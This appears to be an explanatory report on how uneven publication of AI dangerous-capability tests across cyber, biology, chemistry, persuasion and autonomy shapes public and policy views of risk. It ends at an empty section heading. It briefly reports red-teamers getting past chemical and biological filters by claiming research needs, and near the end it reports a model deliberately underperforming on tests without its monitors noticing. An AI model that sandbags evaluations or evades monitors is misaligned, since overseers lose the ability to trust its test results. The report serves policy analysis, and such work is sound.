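# How uneven publication of AI danger tests affects public and policy views of risk

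## Tests for dangerous AI capabilities and how their results reach the public

A dangerous-capability evaluation is a test of whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause serious harm. AI companies run such tests on their new models, usually before release, and some governments and independent research groups run their own. The tests cover five main kinds of risk: cyberattack, biology, chemistry, persuasion, and autonomy (a model's ability to act for long periods without supervision).

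Testers publish more about some of the five than about others. Some results would be dangerous to share, others are worth money to a competitor, and some tests have never been run. Officials, journalists and voters who want to know how dangerous AI is have to rely on this uneven record, which may distort their picture of the risk. The effect may also be small, since people form their views of a technology from many things besides test reports.

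Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) made an early case for this kind of testing in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. They argued that developers have to measure what a model learns in training because they cannot fully foresee it. They distinguished capability evaluations, which test whether a model could cause extreme harm (for example, tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage), from "alignment evaluations", which test whether it would tend to. Even if every capability test were published in full, a risk estimate would still depend on how many people want to do the harm, what other obstacles they face and how well the safeguards hold.

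### Four forms of test

A question set, or benchmark, is the cheapest form of test. The tester gives the model a fixed list of questions and scores the answers, which makes it easy to compare models with one another and over time. The biosecurity group SecureBio designed the Virology Capabilities Test, which consists of questions about how to fix laboratory work that has gone wrong. According to METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in early 2025, even though the experts were answering within their own specialties.

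In a simulated task, the tester gives an AI agent (a model that plans steps and uses software tools) a goal inside a controlled computer environment and records how far it gets. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, published results for two models on tasks that an AI system would need to complete to copy itself and keep running. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models did well at obtaining computing power but were less consistent on the other tasks.

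In expert red-teaming, specialists act as adversaries and try to get harmful help from the model. Bengio and colleagues mention researchers who got past the filters on chemical and biological questions by claiming to need the information for legitimate research. A red team's failure to get harmful help does not prove that the model can't provide it, because results depend on who is on the team, what instructions they have and which tools the model can use.

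Test results also depend on whether a model's safeguards are on. The *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry consortium, separates tests of a model's maximum ability, which testers usually run before adding safeguards, from tests of how well the safeguards work. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) point out in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that a developer who publishes only results with the safeguards on makes the model look less dangerous than it may be once somebody finds a way around them.

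Uplift studies compare how well people do a task with and without an AI model. They are the most expensive kind of test and come closest to showing whether AI would help someone cause harm. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) put 153 people with little or no laboratory experience into a working lab for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They randomly assigned 77 people to have access to leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers off, and 76 to have only the internet. Participants had to work out for themselves how to grow cells, assemble DNA and produce a virus, steps that model building a virus from its known genetic code.

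Four people in the AI group (5.2%) finished the core sequence, against five in the internet group (6.6%). With only nine finishers, the trial had little power to detect a modest effect on completion. The AI group got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, the AI group's estimated success rate on a typical task was about 1.4 times the internet group's, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

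The same company can get different results from different kinds of test. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a trial in which participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Expert graders gave much higher scores to participants who had the company's Claude models than to those who had only the internet. An earlier trial of basic laboratory work, with eight participants, had found no sign that the models helped.

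Most of these studies avoid work on actual weapons for legal and safety reasons. Testing whether AI helps with a real weapon might break national security law or the treaties banning biological and chemical weapons, so researchers use proxy tasks, which are harmless but require the same skills. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), for example, Los Alamos National Laboratory staff with no laboratory experience tried to alter *E. coli* bacteria to produce a marker substance. Experts must judge how well success at a proxy task predicts success with a weapon, and they can disagree even when they have all the data.

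Companies seldom run every form of test on every model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) lays out a rough order. A developer first checks whether the new model scores below an older one that it already considers safe. If it does not, the developer tests whether the model can supply particular skills an attacker would fail without, such as laboratory technique. Simulating a large part of an attack with human participants becomes worthwhile only if the model seems to supply those skills. The stages overlap in practice, but this order suggests that the strongest evidence will accumulate in domains where simpler tests have already raised concern. Sparse evidence in other domains therefore does not necessarily mean that developers are withholding results.

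### The five domains

Cyber tests check whether a model can find flaws in computer systems, write code that exploits them and operate inside a network without detection. Biology tests check whether it can help someone obtain, make or spread a dangerous pathogen or biological toxin, and chemistry tests do the same for toxic chemicals. Persuasion tests measure whether a model can change people's beliefs, including toward falsehoods, or get them to do things they otherwise would not. Autonomy tests check whether a model can carry out long tasks unsupervised, copy itself to other computers and keep the copies running, or do AI research. These abilities could let a model escape human control or speed up the development of its successors.

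The lines between domains are partly a convention. Shevlane and colleagues put all weapons under one heading but split autonomy across several. Developers usually report chemistry together with biology, often within a larger category that includes radiological and nuclear weapons. Bengio and colleagues observe that chemistry has been tested less than biology, so readers cannot assume that a verdict on "chemical and biological" risk reflects much testing of the chemical risk.

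### Who tests, and where the results appear

Developers do much of the testing themselves. They know their models best and have the deepest access to them. Shevlane and colleagues considered internal testing irreplaceable for these reasons, but also wanted outside researchers and independent auditors involved. Government testers include the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which have both examined Anthropic's models before release. Outside evaluators include METR and SecureBio.

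Most developers' results reach the public in a system card, which reports the developer's safety tests of a model. Some developers also publish risk reports, which use the test results to argue for an overall judgment of danger. Government institutes publish their own reports, and academic or nonprofit researchers publish papers, sometimes in journals. Each company decides what goes into its own system cards and releases them on a commercial schedule. In 2025, McCaslin and colleagues found little consistency among system cards, many of which left out basic facts about how the company had run its tests.

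### Capability thresholds

Test results affect a company's own decisions mainly through capability thresholds. These are levels of ability, set in advance, at which the developer promises stronger safeguards. OpenAI's 2025 framework had two. A model reached "High" if it could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm", and "Critical" if it could open up new ones. At "Critical", the company would halt development until adequate safeguards were in place. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference, recommends such thresholds wherever the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse.

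It is easy to read too much into news that a model has triggered a threshold's safeguards, because headlines often omit whether the developer confirmed a dangerous capability or only failed to rule it out. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it switched on a higher level of protection against misuse for weapons as a precaution. The company could no longer rule out that the model could give a novice serious help, but it had not established this.

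Thresholds also influence which capabilities companies test. In Bengio and colleagues' comparison of 2025 frameworks, Google DeepMind and Nvidia listed manipulation or persuasion as a covered risk, while OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft did not. A company with no threshold for persuasion has less reason to measure it and can't report whether a model has crossed one.

### Information hazards and attention hazards

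Some of what testers learn would help an attacker. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk that comes from "the dissemination or the potential dissemination of (true) information" that "may cause harm ...". For example, a burglar could use information about where a household keeps its money and when the owners will be out.

An attention hazard arises when publicity points ill-intentioned people to a promising method or target, even one that is already public knowledge. An adversary has to search countless ways of doing harm for one that works, and publicity shortens that search. Bostrom worried that defenders who talk mostly about viruses could lead an enemy to see them as more promising than chemical weapons or explosives. Secrecy can also create the attention it was meant to prevent. Bostrom's harmless example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book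 by Peter Wright that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. A conspicuous gap in a system card might attract attention in the same way.

Companies cite both hazards when they keep details of biology tests private, for instance in the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*. But calling information hazardous does not settle whether it should be withheld. Bostrom catalogued such hazards without trying to weigh them against the benefits of openness. His catalogue even includes a firm losing trade secrets to a rival, which is a much weaker reason to withhold information from the public than a terrorist obtaining a weapon recipe.

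### How uneven publication could distort views of risk

The hypothesis that uneven publication distorts views of AI risk is a chain of four claims:

1. Disclosure norms, the written or customary rules about which test details become public, differ by domain.
2. As a result, the public record is fuller for some domains than for others.
3. As a result, the public, the press and policymakers pay more attention to some domains than to others.
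4. As a result, risk estimates and policies differ from those that full information would support.

The connection between publication norms and public opinion could fail at any step. For example, norms might differ a great deal while most people take their ideas about AI from films and news of actual attacks. Uneven publication would then have little effect on public opinion, though it could still mislead the specialists who read system cards.

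Showing that norms differ between domains requires the rules themselves, or testimony from people who follow them, in every domain and not only in biology. Comparing the public record requires applying a fixed checklist to the same model across all five domains. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) does part of this by scoring the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against a checklist by McCaslin and colleagues. But the first version of that checklist covers only chemical and biological question sets, so the scores allow comparisons between companies but not between domains. A full comparison would also have to distinguish tests that a company ran but did not disclose from tests that it never ran.

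Surveys and counts of news stories can show where attention goes, but they cannot by themselves show that the published record caused that attention. Anthropic noted in 2025 that every safety framework from a leading developer mentioned biological risk, and explained its own focus on that risk partly by how far an outbreak could spread. If companies test heavily for biological risk because people already fear pandemics, then public attention is shaping the published record. Experiments that change only what readers see can avoid this problem.

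The claim about risk estimates and policy is the hardest to test, because nobody can observe what people would believe if they had seen everything. Researchers can partly make up for this by asking people who have seen the unpublished material, studying cases in which it later came out, or asking forecasters in advance how a given result would change their estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a survey of the last kind, in which 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists stated how different outcomes of the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues would change their forecasts of biological risk. Their answers give some idea of how much a missing result might have changed risk estimates.

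Uneven publication can lead people to underestimate or overestimate risk. When no results are published for a domain, people may assume it is safe or suspect the worst. Partial results can also mislead either way. Someone who knew only o3's virology score in the summer of 2025 would probably have expected novices with AI to far outperform the internet group in the laboratory, which did not happen. But the laboratory completion rates alone would not have shown that the AI group led at nearly every step. Bengio and colleagues reviewed chemical and biological testing as a whole and concluded that it was unclear whether the tests underestimate or overestimate the risk.

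## Why each field publishes or withholds

AI testers mostly inherited their disclosure norms from older fields. Computer security researchers had long published software flaws once a fix was available. Biologists had publicly debated whether to publish the methods for making a dangerous flu virus. Psychologists routinely published experiments on persuasion, and technology companies kept their research methods from rivals. The norms differ largely because people can fix some dangers within weeks of finding them and have no fix for others.

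### Cyber: publish once there is a fix

Someone who finds a flaw in a piece of software and announces it at once arms attackers before users can protect themselves. But keeping quiet leaves the flaw for the next person to find, and gives the software's maker little reason to hurry. Security researchers settled on a compromise called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. A typical version is Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, which covers flaws that the company's models find in other people's software. For reports made from January 2027, it works like this:

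1. **Private report.** A human researcher usually confirms the flaw, and Anthropic reports it privately to the people who maintain the software, with a suggested fix where it has one. If nobody replies within 15 days, the company turns to an outside coordinator.
2. **Fix.** The maintainers write a patch and release it to users.
3. **Deadline.** Anthropic aims to make the flaw public after 30 days if it is serious and 45 days if it is not, or when the patch comes out, if that is sooner. Maintainers who are making progress can ask for another 14 days. If attackers are already using the flaw, the target is seven days.
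4. **Publication of the details.** Anthropic generally waits 30 days after the patch before it publishes full technical details, so that users have time to install the fix.

Publishing a software flaw is fairly safe once a fix exists, because attackers can then use the information only against machines whose owners have not updated. Other programmers can learn from the mistake, and outsiders can check that the flaw was real. A publication deadline also gives the company a reason to repair the flaw.

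These rules were written for software flaws, but they also affect what the public learns about AI. The most convincing evidence that a model can hack is a list of real flaws it has found, and a developer who follows the rules must delay publishing that list. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a program in which about 50 partner organizations searched important software for flaws with Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company had not released to the public. Anthropic called disclosed flaws a "lagging indicator" of what models can do, and in the meantime it published totals and a few examples.

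### When models find flaws faster than people fix them

Coordinated disclosure works only if maintainers can keep up with the reports. By May 2026, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down. Anthropic said that most deadlines were still some way off and that its count probably missed some patches, but it acknowledged that it was adding to an overloaded system.

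The backlog remained in November, when Anthropic (2026) counted on a public dashboard 37,966 possible flaws that its models had found in a year. It had reported 5,087 to maintainers and knew of patches for 629, about one in eight of those reported, though some of the reports were only days old. Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check, and some of those may be false alarms. Outside security firms had to confirm the rest before Anthropic reported them, and Anthropic described this human review as the step that limited how many flaws it could report.

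Outsiders have to take a lot on trust. In Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier found something "fishy" in the early figures and objected to the company's refusal to release details. Anthropic's dashboard partly addresses this by listing a hash for each finding, a string of characters computed from the finding's text that does not reveal the text. When the company publishes the finding, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that the text has not changed. Until then, readers cannot tell from the hash how serious the flaw is.

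Keeping a flaw secret also protects users less than it used to. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) explains why Project Zero, a Google team that looks for security flaws, changed its rules in November 2026. AI makes it more likely that several people will find the same flaw, and it lets attackers work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately. Project Zero now publishes a flaw 90 days after reporting it, generally whether or not a fix exists. The limit will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. The team also dropped the extra 30 days it used to give users to install a patch, saying the delay created "a false sense of secrecy".

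Anthropic reached a similar view of the main deadline in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), which cites a rising rate of rediscovery as a reason to cut the old 90-day window. But the company kept a delay after the patch, shortening it from 45 days to 30, so two leading practitioners disagree about whether that delay still protects anyone.

The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes a case that supports the stricter view. The researcher Hyunwoo Kim had agreed with Linux distributors to keep a flaw called "Dirty Frag" secret for five days while they prepared patches. Within hours, others who had independently found the same class of flaw published it. No distributor had a patch ready, and Microsoft confirmed attacks within a day.

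The danger may be smaller than such cases suggest. CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* reports that the security firm VulnCheck found attackers were no more likely to exploit AI-discovered flaws than other flaws in the first half of 2026. That comparison does not show whether AI has made attackers faster at exploiting every kind of flaw, which is Google's main worry.

Some security flaws cannot be fixed with a patch. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that unreleased models at both companies had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The remedy is to move every affected system to a new standard, which US and British authorities want done by the start of 2031, according to ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026). The companies told the US government what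 they had found and said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, but they are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

Governments have been just as guarded. Martin's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (2026) reports that a senior British official confirmed the discovery was new and valid but would not name the algorithms. Cryptographers disagree about this secrecy. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI与Anthropic加强最强模型管控，不公开密码学研究方法* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Wall Street Journal* story, Schneier wants the findings published because others will soon reproduce them and may already have done so. Nick Sullivan, a cryptographer who has worked at Apple and Cloudflare, also thinks others may reproduce them, but argues that temporary secrecy gives defenders time. Without a quick fix, the norm in cybersecurity has become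 close to the one in biology, with officials announcing that a danger exists but withholding the evidence.

### Biology: no date when publication becomes safe

A new vaccine usually takes months or years to develop, test and distribute, and a method can't be taken back once readers have seen it. Biologists therefore have no equivalent of the software patch, which security researchers use to decide when to publish.

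Scientists argued publicly in 2011 and 2012 over whether to publish the full details of two bird flu experiments. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had made forms of H5N1 that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. In December 2011 a US government advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to print the conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the work. Critics replied that public health laboratories needed to know the mutations in order to recognize a dangerous strain in the wild.

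The board's compromise between publishing everything and publishing nothing failed partly because officials found no workable way to get the full papers to people with a legitimate need for them. In February 2012, participants at a World Health Organization meeting favored publishing in full after a delay. In March, after reading revised versions, the board reversed itself and supported full publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers came out within months.

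In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum proposed a similar compromise for tests of AI in biology. Its reporting tiers sort 18 kinds of information by who should see them, and the tier for eight of these may change depending on the result. The tiers reflect the preliminary thinking of the Forum's member companies and are not binding.

| Tier | Information | What the Forum recommends | May change with the result? |
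|---|---|---|---|
| 1: public | Research question | State it clearly | No |
| | Scientific domain | Name the field, and the subfield in general terms | No |
| | High-level methods | Give the type of test; for a question set, add one sample question without hazardous details | No |
| | Methods of public benchmarks | Report in full | No |
| | Participant profile | Describe participants' experience with biology and AI | No |
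| | Models tested | Name them, without drawing attention to especially vulnerable ones | Yes |
| | Task examples | Publish harmless ones | Yes |
| | Analysis methodology | Explain how the results were calculated | Yes |
| | Key high-level findings | Give accuracy, human baselines and general risk level | Yes |
| | Results on public benchmarks | Report in full | No |
| | Study limitations | Admit weaknesses such as low statistical power | No |
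| 2: trusted networks | Full threat models | Share detailed attack scenarios, but keep the gravest mostly private | Yes |
| | In-depth methods | Share sensitive or proprietary parts of the design | No |
| | Detailed analysis | Share what results on proxy tasks imply about real harm | Yes |
| | Model enhancements | Share techniques that bring out more of a model's ability | Yes |
| 3: private | Specific model vulnerabilities | Tell only those who need to know, until a fix or a set time such as 12 months | Yes |
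| | Training data | Keep private the data that improve a model's biology scores | No |
| | Private datasets | Share only with developers, evaluators and security officials who need them | No |

The trusted networks in the middle tier include government agencies, selected researchers, other AI developers and key vendors. The Forum says the detailed methods of uplift studies should be shared only within these networks or kept private. As a result, the public sees the least detail about how these studies are designed, although they come closest to measuring real danger. Many experts wanted model enhancements made public, but the Forum found too little agreement to put them in the top tier.

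The rule for model vulnerabilities comes from computer security, a field that Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* also drew on for a way to let AI developers warn one another of risks. The rule suits a trick that gets past a model's filters, because the developer can block the trick before describing it, but blocking it does nothing about dangerous biological knowledge that has already reached the public.

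### More detail when the news is good

Under results-dependent disclosure, testers decide what to publish based on what they found. The Frontier Model Forum notes that some experts want more openness about everything when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability. Outsiders need to be able to check such a claim, and publishing a test that found no dangerous ability reveals less sensitive information. If the model has crossed a capability threshold, however, researchers "may choose" to keep most of the potentially harmful information private. The public might then learn only the overall level of risk.

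Suppose a company tests two models and finds that only the second could help a novice make a weapon. Under this rule, it might publish sample tasks, methods and detailed scores for the first model but only a single line about the second. Each decision is sensible by itself, but together they give the public the least evidence about the more dangerous model, which can bias readers' estimates of the risk. They also make it hard for outsiders to challenge a company that has exaggerated a danger.

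The Frontier Model Forum applies similar caution to its own work, promising in *AI-Bio Workstream* to publish material on AI and biological threats only after experts have reviewed it. The Forum's *Publications* page, which runs to July 2026, lists no later version of the March 2025 tiers and no similar set for another domain since.

### Chemistry: the finding without the molecules

Chemistry has a well-known precedent for publishing a warning without the dangerous details. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company that uses AI to look for new drugs, was invited to speak at a Swiss conference on chemical and biological threats. To prepare, its researchers used their drug-design software to search for toxic molecules. Overnight it produced tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical weapons and many new molecules that it rated highly toxic.

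According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, the result made the researchers uneasy, and they decided not to narrow down the list or test any of the molecules. Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues (2022) described the exercise in a journal commentary, *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, without publishing a list of the molecules. They also briefed the White House science office and proposed controls such as checking users' credentials. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) presented the paper as a "wake-up call" for the drug industry.

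Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefense scholar at George Mason University, was less convinced. She told Scientific American that past weapons programs had repeatedly shown that what looks possible in theory may not work in practice, and that regulation could be premature. The public had learned that software could propose toxic molecules, but not whether anyone could make or use the new ones. The researchers did not know either, because the hazard had kept them from testing this, so a more open publication policy could not have revealed the answer.

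AI companies usually report chemistry together with biology, so they probably treat both with the same caution. The case for caution is weaker for chemistry in one respect, because a chemical agent does not reproduce and spread from person to person, which limits the harm one disclosure could do. But as with biology, people cannot be patched against a poison the way software can be patched against an attack, and a working recipe would stay useful to an attacker for years.

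### Persuasion: ordinary experiments on volunteers

In a typical persuasion experiment, researchers ask volunteers for their views on an issue, have them talk with a chatbot, and then ask again. The participants consent, the topics are usually ones people already argue about, and the researchers can correct any falsehoods at the end. A university ethics board can approve such an experiment in much the same way as a study of advertising. Academics can run it on a public model without the developer's help, and their careers depend on publishing the results.

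Publication also gives manipulators little new information. Political campaigns and advertisers already test which messages work, and knowing the average change in opinion doesn't show someone how to cause it. A propagandist could copy an especially effective set of chatbot instructions, but researchers can leave out the instructions and still report the size of the effect.

Concerns about consent strongly affect which research on AI persuasion gets published. In 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich had AI accounts argue with users of a Reddit debating forum who did not know they were in an experiment. After the forum's moderators complained publicly, the researchers decided not to publish. Because of such ethical limits, published research covers persuasion among willing participants better than covert manipulation. Journals also cannot fill every gap left by companies, because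 only companies can see how their products affect users over months of ordinary conversation.

### Autonomy: keeping evidence from rivals

Tests of whether a model can work unsupervised or speed up AI research are of little use to a terrorist, but another AI company could learn much more from them. To show how far its models are speeding up its own research, a developer may have to reveal details that competitors would especially want to know, such as which tools its staff use, which experiments worked and how quickly its unreleased models are improving.

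No published rule for autonomy states this motive as plainly as the Forum's tiers state the reasons for caution in biology, so the conclusion rests mostly on incentives and a few cases. For example, Anthropic redacted much of the evidence in METR's 2026 assessment of the company's research speed, saying it could accelerate other developers. A company that thinks the race to build stronger AI is itself dangerous can sincerely consider such information hazardous. But secrecy also protects the company's lead, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much each reason mattered.

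The commercial motive applies mainly to evidence from inside a company. Independent testers can publish a released model's results on a standard set of software tasks without revealing how the developer built it. Some autonomy results are dangerous to publish, such as details of how a model evaded its monitors, but a developer may be able to fix the monitors before publishing.

### Three reasons for silence

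A report may leave something out because publishing it would be dangerous or hurt commercial interests, or because nobody ran a test. Each of these causes calls for a different remedy.

If the information is hazardous, the developer can still show it to a government agency or a vetted expert, who can tell the public whether the developer's summary is fair. The reason to withhold it may end once there is a fix. A company can also show commercial secrets to an outsider who promises confidentiality. But commercial secrecy is a reason to withhold harmless findings as well as alarming ones, and it may last as long as the information would help a competitor. If nobody ran the test, more openness can reveal only that it wasn't run, though the company may have had a good reason to skip it, such as a cheaper test that raised no concern.

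The reasons for withholding often overlap. The Frontier Model Forum allows public reports to omit detailed methods that are too sensitive or proprietary, and it cites both misuse and proprietary concerns as grounds for keeping training data private. A company could follow this advice and still leave readers unable to tell whether it was protecting the public or its business. Testers also keep some questions secret so that future models cannot learn the answers in training, but that is not a reason to withhold the scores.

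### Does biology withhold too much?

The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that fuller reports build trust, let other researchers repeat and compare studies, and help the field improve its methods. These benefits are greatest when a company claims that its model has crossed a dangerous threshold, which is when the Forum's rule allows the least detail. Withholding detail may also hurt defenders. Public health laboratories wanted the H5N1 mutations to watch for them, and companies that sell synthetic DNA might want to know which steps of an attack AI makes easier.

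Withholding a test result also leaves the ability in the model. If the model is already public, an attacker can try it, much as Schneier expects other researchers to rediscover the cryptographic flaws. Researchers can also publish a lot about a test without giving an obvious recipe for harm. Hong and colleagues described the design and results of their laboratory trial in detail, although their finding was fairly reassuring, so a rule based on results would have allowed publication anyway.

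Defenders of the current norm reply that publishing too much is worse than publishing too little, because a company can later publish what it withholds today but cannot take back what it has published. If the information could contribute to a pandemic, even a small chance of helping an attacker may outweigh a large benefit to science. Even when a model is public, a detailed test report would save an attacker the work of discovering which of many tasks the model does well. Defenders add that trusted experts can check the evidence in private, but this requires a working network of experts with access, and officials could not set one up in time for the H5N1 papers.

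The reply is convincing for attack scenarios, hazardous test questions and ways around a model's safeguards, but much less so for the number of people in a trial, their experience, the scores of a human comparison group or the uncertainty in a result. These details would not help anyone make a weapon, and the Forum puts participant profiles, human baselines and study limitations in its public tier. Even when a model has crossed a threshold, a company could often publish the size of the effect without naming the steps where the model helped, much as Urbina and colleagues published their warning without the molecules. If a system card omits such basic facts, the reason is more likely to be commercial interest or careless reporting than the danger of a biological attack.

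## What AI companies publish in each domain

OpenAI publishes more about biology than about persuasion, although persuasion tests are safer to publish. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card*, released on November 17, 2026, has chapters on three kinds of dangerous ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research). It has no chapter on persuasion. The biology tests run from page 7 to page 22, according to Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). In the GPT-5.2 card, from December 2025, biology and chemistry together took up about three pages.

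Other companies divide the risks differently. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers cybersecurity, machine learning research, harmful manipulation, and a single category for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) also has sections on weapons, cybersecurity and manipulation, but treats loss of control as a question of the model's behavior, separate from its capabilities. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model in two forms. Fable, the general-use form, has extra safeguards against some tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic discusses automated AI research in separate risk reports as well.

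Outside testers have added two unusually detailed documents. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers the stronger of the two GPT-6.2 models, Astra and Sol. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) follows eleven weeks of work inside the company. Readers of all these documents learn very different things about each domain:

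| Domain | Danger the companies try to measure | Example of a published result | OpenAI's rating of GPT-6.2 Astra | Outside testing | What readers did not get |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance | GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 42.4% of one set of exploit-writing tasks; OpenAI's previous model managed 30.3% | Critical | OpenAI used some outside experts' tests | Two new flaws that OpenAI was still reporting to the software's maintainers |
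| Biology | Helping someone plan, make and release a biological weapon | GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on a virology test; human experts scored 21.6% | High, jointly with chemistry | SecureBio published a full technical report | What two pandemic experts learned from a model without safeguards |
| Chemistry | Treated together with biology | Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with older Gemini models on a set of chemical and biological questions | High, jointly with biology | SecureBio tested only biology | A rating for chemistry alone |
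| Persuasion | Substantially changing people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes settings | xAI gave its methods and results for Grok 4.20 | None | Academics run experiments on released models | Any rating from OpenAI |
| Autonomy | Speeding up AI research | Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before | High, for self-improvement | METR had long access to one company | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

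### Companies report on the risks they track

Whether a company has a capability threshold for a domain explains this record better than how dangerous the results would be to publish. The clearest case is persuasion, which OpenAI stopped tracking as a risk category in 2025. That September, Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation, covering models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes settings. By November, manipulation was one of the four domains in Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro. A persuasion score is no more dangerous to publish at OpenAI than at Google, so information hazards cannot explain the difference.

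OpenAI may have had good reasons for the change. A company can act against political manipulation through its rules for users, and it can study persuasion without setting a threshold for it. But the GPT-6.2 card includes no rating for persuasion, so readers have no official answer to whether the new model is more dangerous in this respect than the last one. Academic experiments only partly fill the gap, since most start after a model is on sale.

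Thresholds also influence which tests appear within a domain. OpenAI's previous flagship, GPT-6 Astra, had already reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, and the main cyber tests in the GPT-6.2 card relate to that level. In biology, where GPT-6.2 Astra is rated "High", the card has separate groups of tests for "High" and "Critical". The main self-improvement tests are for "High", and GPT-6.2 Astra is the first publicly released model to reach that level. Google seems to work similarly. According to a summary by the website ConductAtlas, Google gave Gemini 3.1 Pro extra cyber tests because its predecessor had reached an alert threshold.

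The public record is uneven, as the hypothesis predicts, but much of the unevenness arises before anyone decides what to disclose. This weakens the claim that disclosure norms make the record uneven, which is the first step in the argument that those norms distort views of risk.

The evidence here comes from only a handful of companies, and their thresholds depend partly on how severe the hazard is. A company may set a threshold for biological weapons because a pandemic would be so destructive, and keep some of the results private for the same reason. The most dangerous subject can therefore have both the longest published chapter and the most withheld results.

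### Sixteen pages on biology

A reader can finish a long chapter on biology and learn little about the chance of a real attack. Turner picked out several tests in the GPT-6.2 card that were new to him, and three of them use harmless tasks.

In Bio-Probe, the model reads about an experiment and estimates how likely the result is to support a given hypothesis. OpenAI took the answers from 21 unpublished results supplied by seven academics. In EUREKA-Bench, the model has to invent methods for prediction problems in computational biology, such as how stable a protein will be. OpenAI grades each method's accuracy and novelty separately.

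The third test, by Sequitur Research, takes place in a simulated laboratory. The model has to change the DNA of three harmless organisms, which would take weeks in a real laboratory. Once it starts, it designs the experiment, operates the instruments, recovers from its mistakes and interprets the data without help.

These skills would be as useful to someone making a vaccine as to someone making a weapon. A reader can't estimate danger from a score without knowing what score would be worrying. OpenAI says that it does "not yet have an indicative threshold" for the simulated laboratory, so even a perfect score would leave the reader unsure how much the danger had grown.

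OpenAI also ran a test much closer to the real danger. It gave two leading experts in pandemic science a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards and asked them to draw out sensitive information about existing and new biological threats. They used short, open-ended prompts, as an attacker without specialist knowledge might. OpenAI did not publish the experts' specific findings, saying this could draw attention to harmful ideas. It published only their overall verdict that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into new threats.

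That limit is reasonable, because details of new biological threats are extremely hazardous. But it means that OpenAI described the harmless tests at length and gave only a brief conclusion about the test closest to an attack. That conclusion was reassuring, and outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI would have published an alarming one as readily.

After reading the whole card, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that scores had slipped slightly on the tests for "High" biological ability and improved a little overall on those for "Critical". He doubted that the model belonged at "Critical" but was not confident. He also worried that the model might have recognized the tests and deliberately underperformed.

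OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives some support to that worry. It reports that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform on tests without its monitors noticing. These findings came mostly from exercises in which testers told the model to evade monitoring, so they do not show that it does so unprompted. Still, a company could publish every score it has and leave readers underestimating the danger.

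### How much SecureBio could publish

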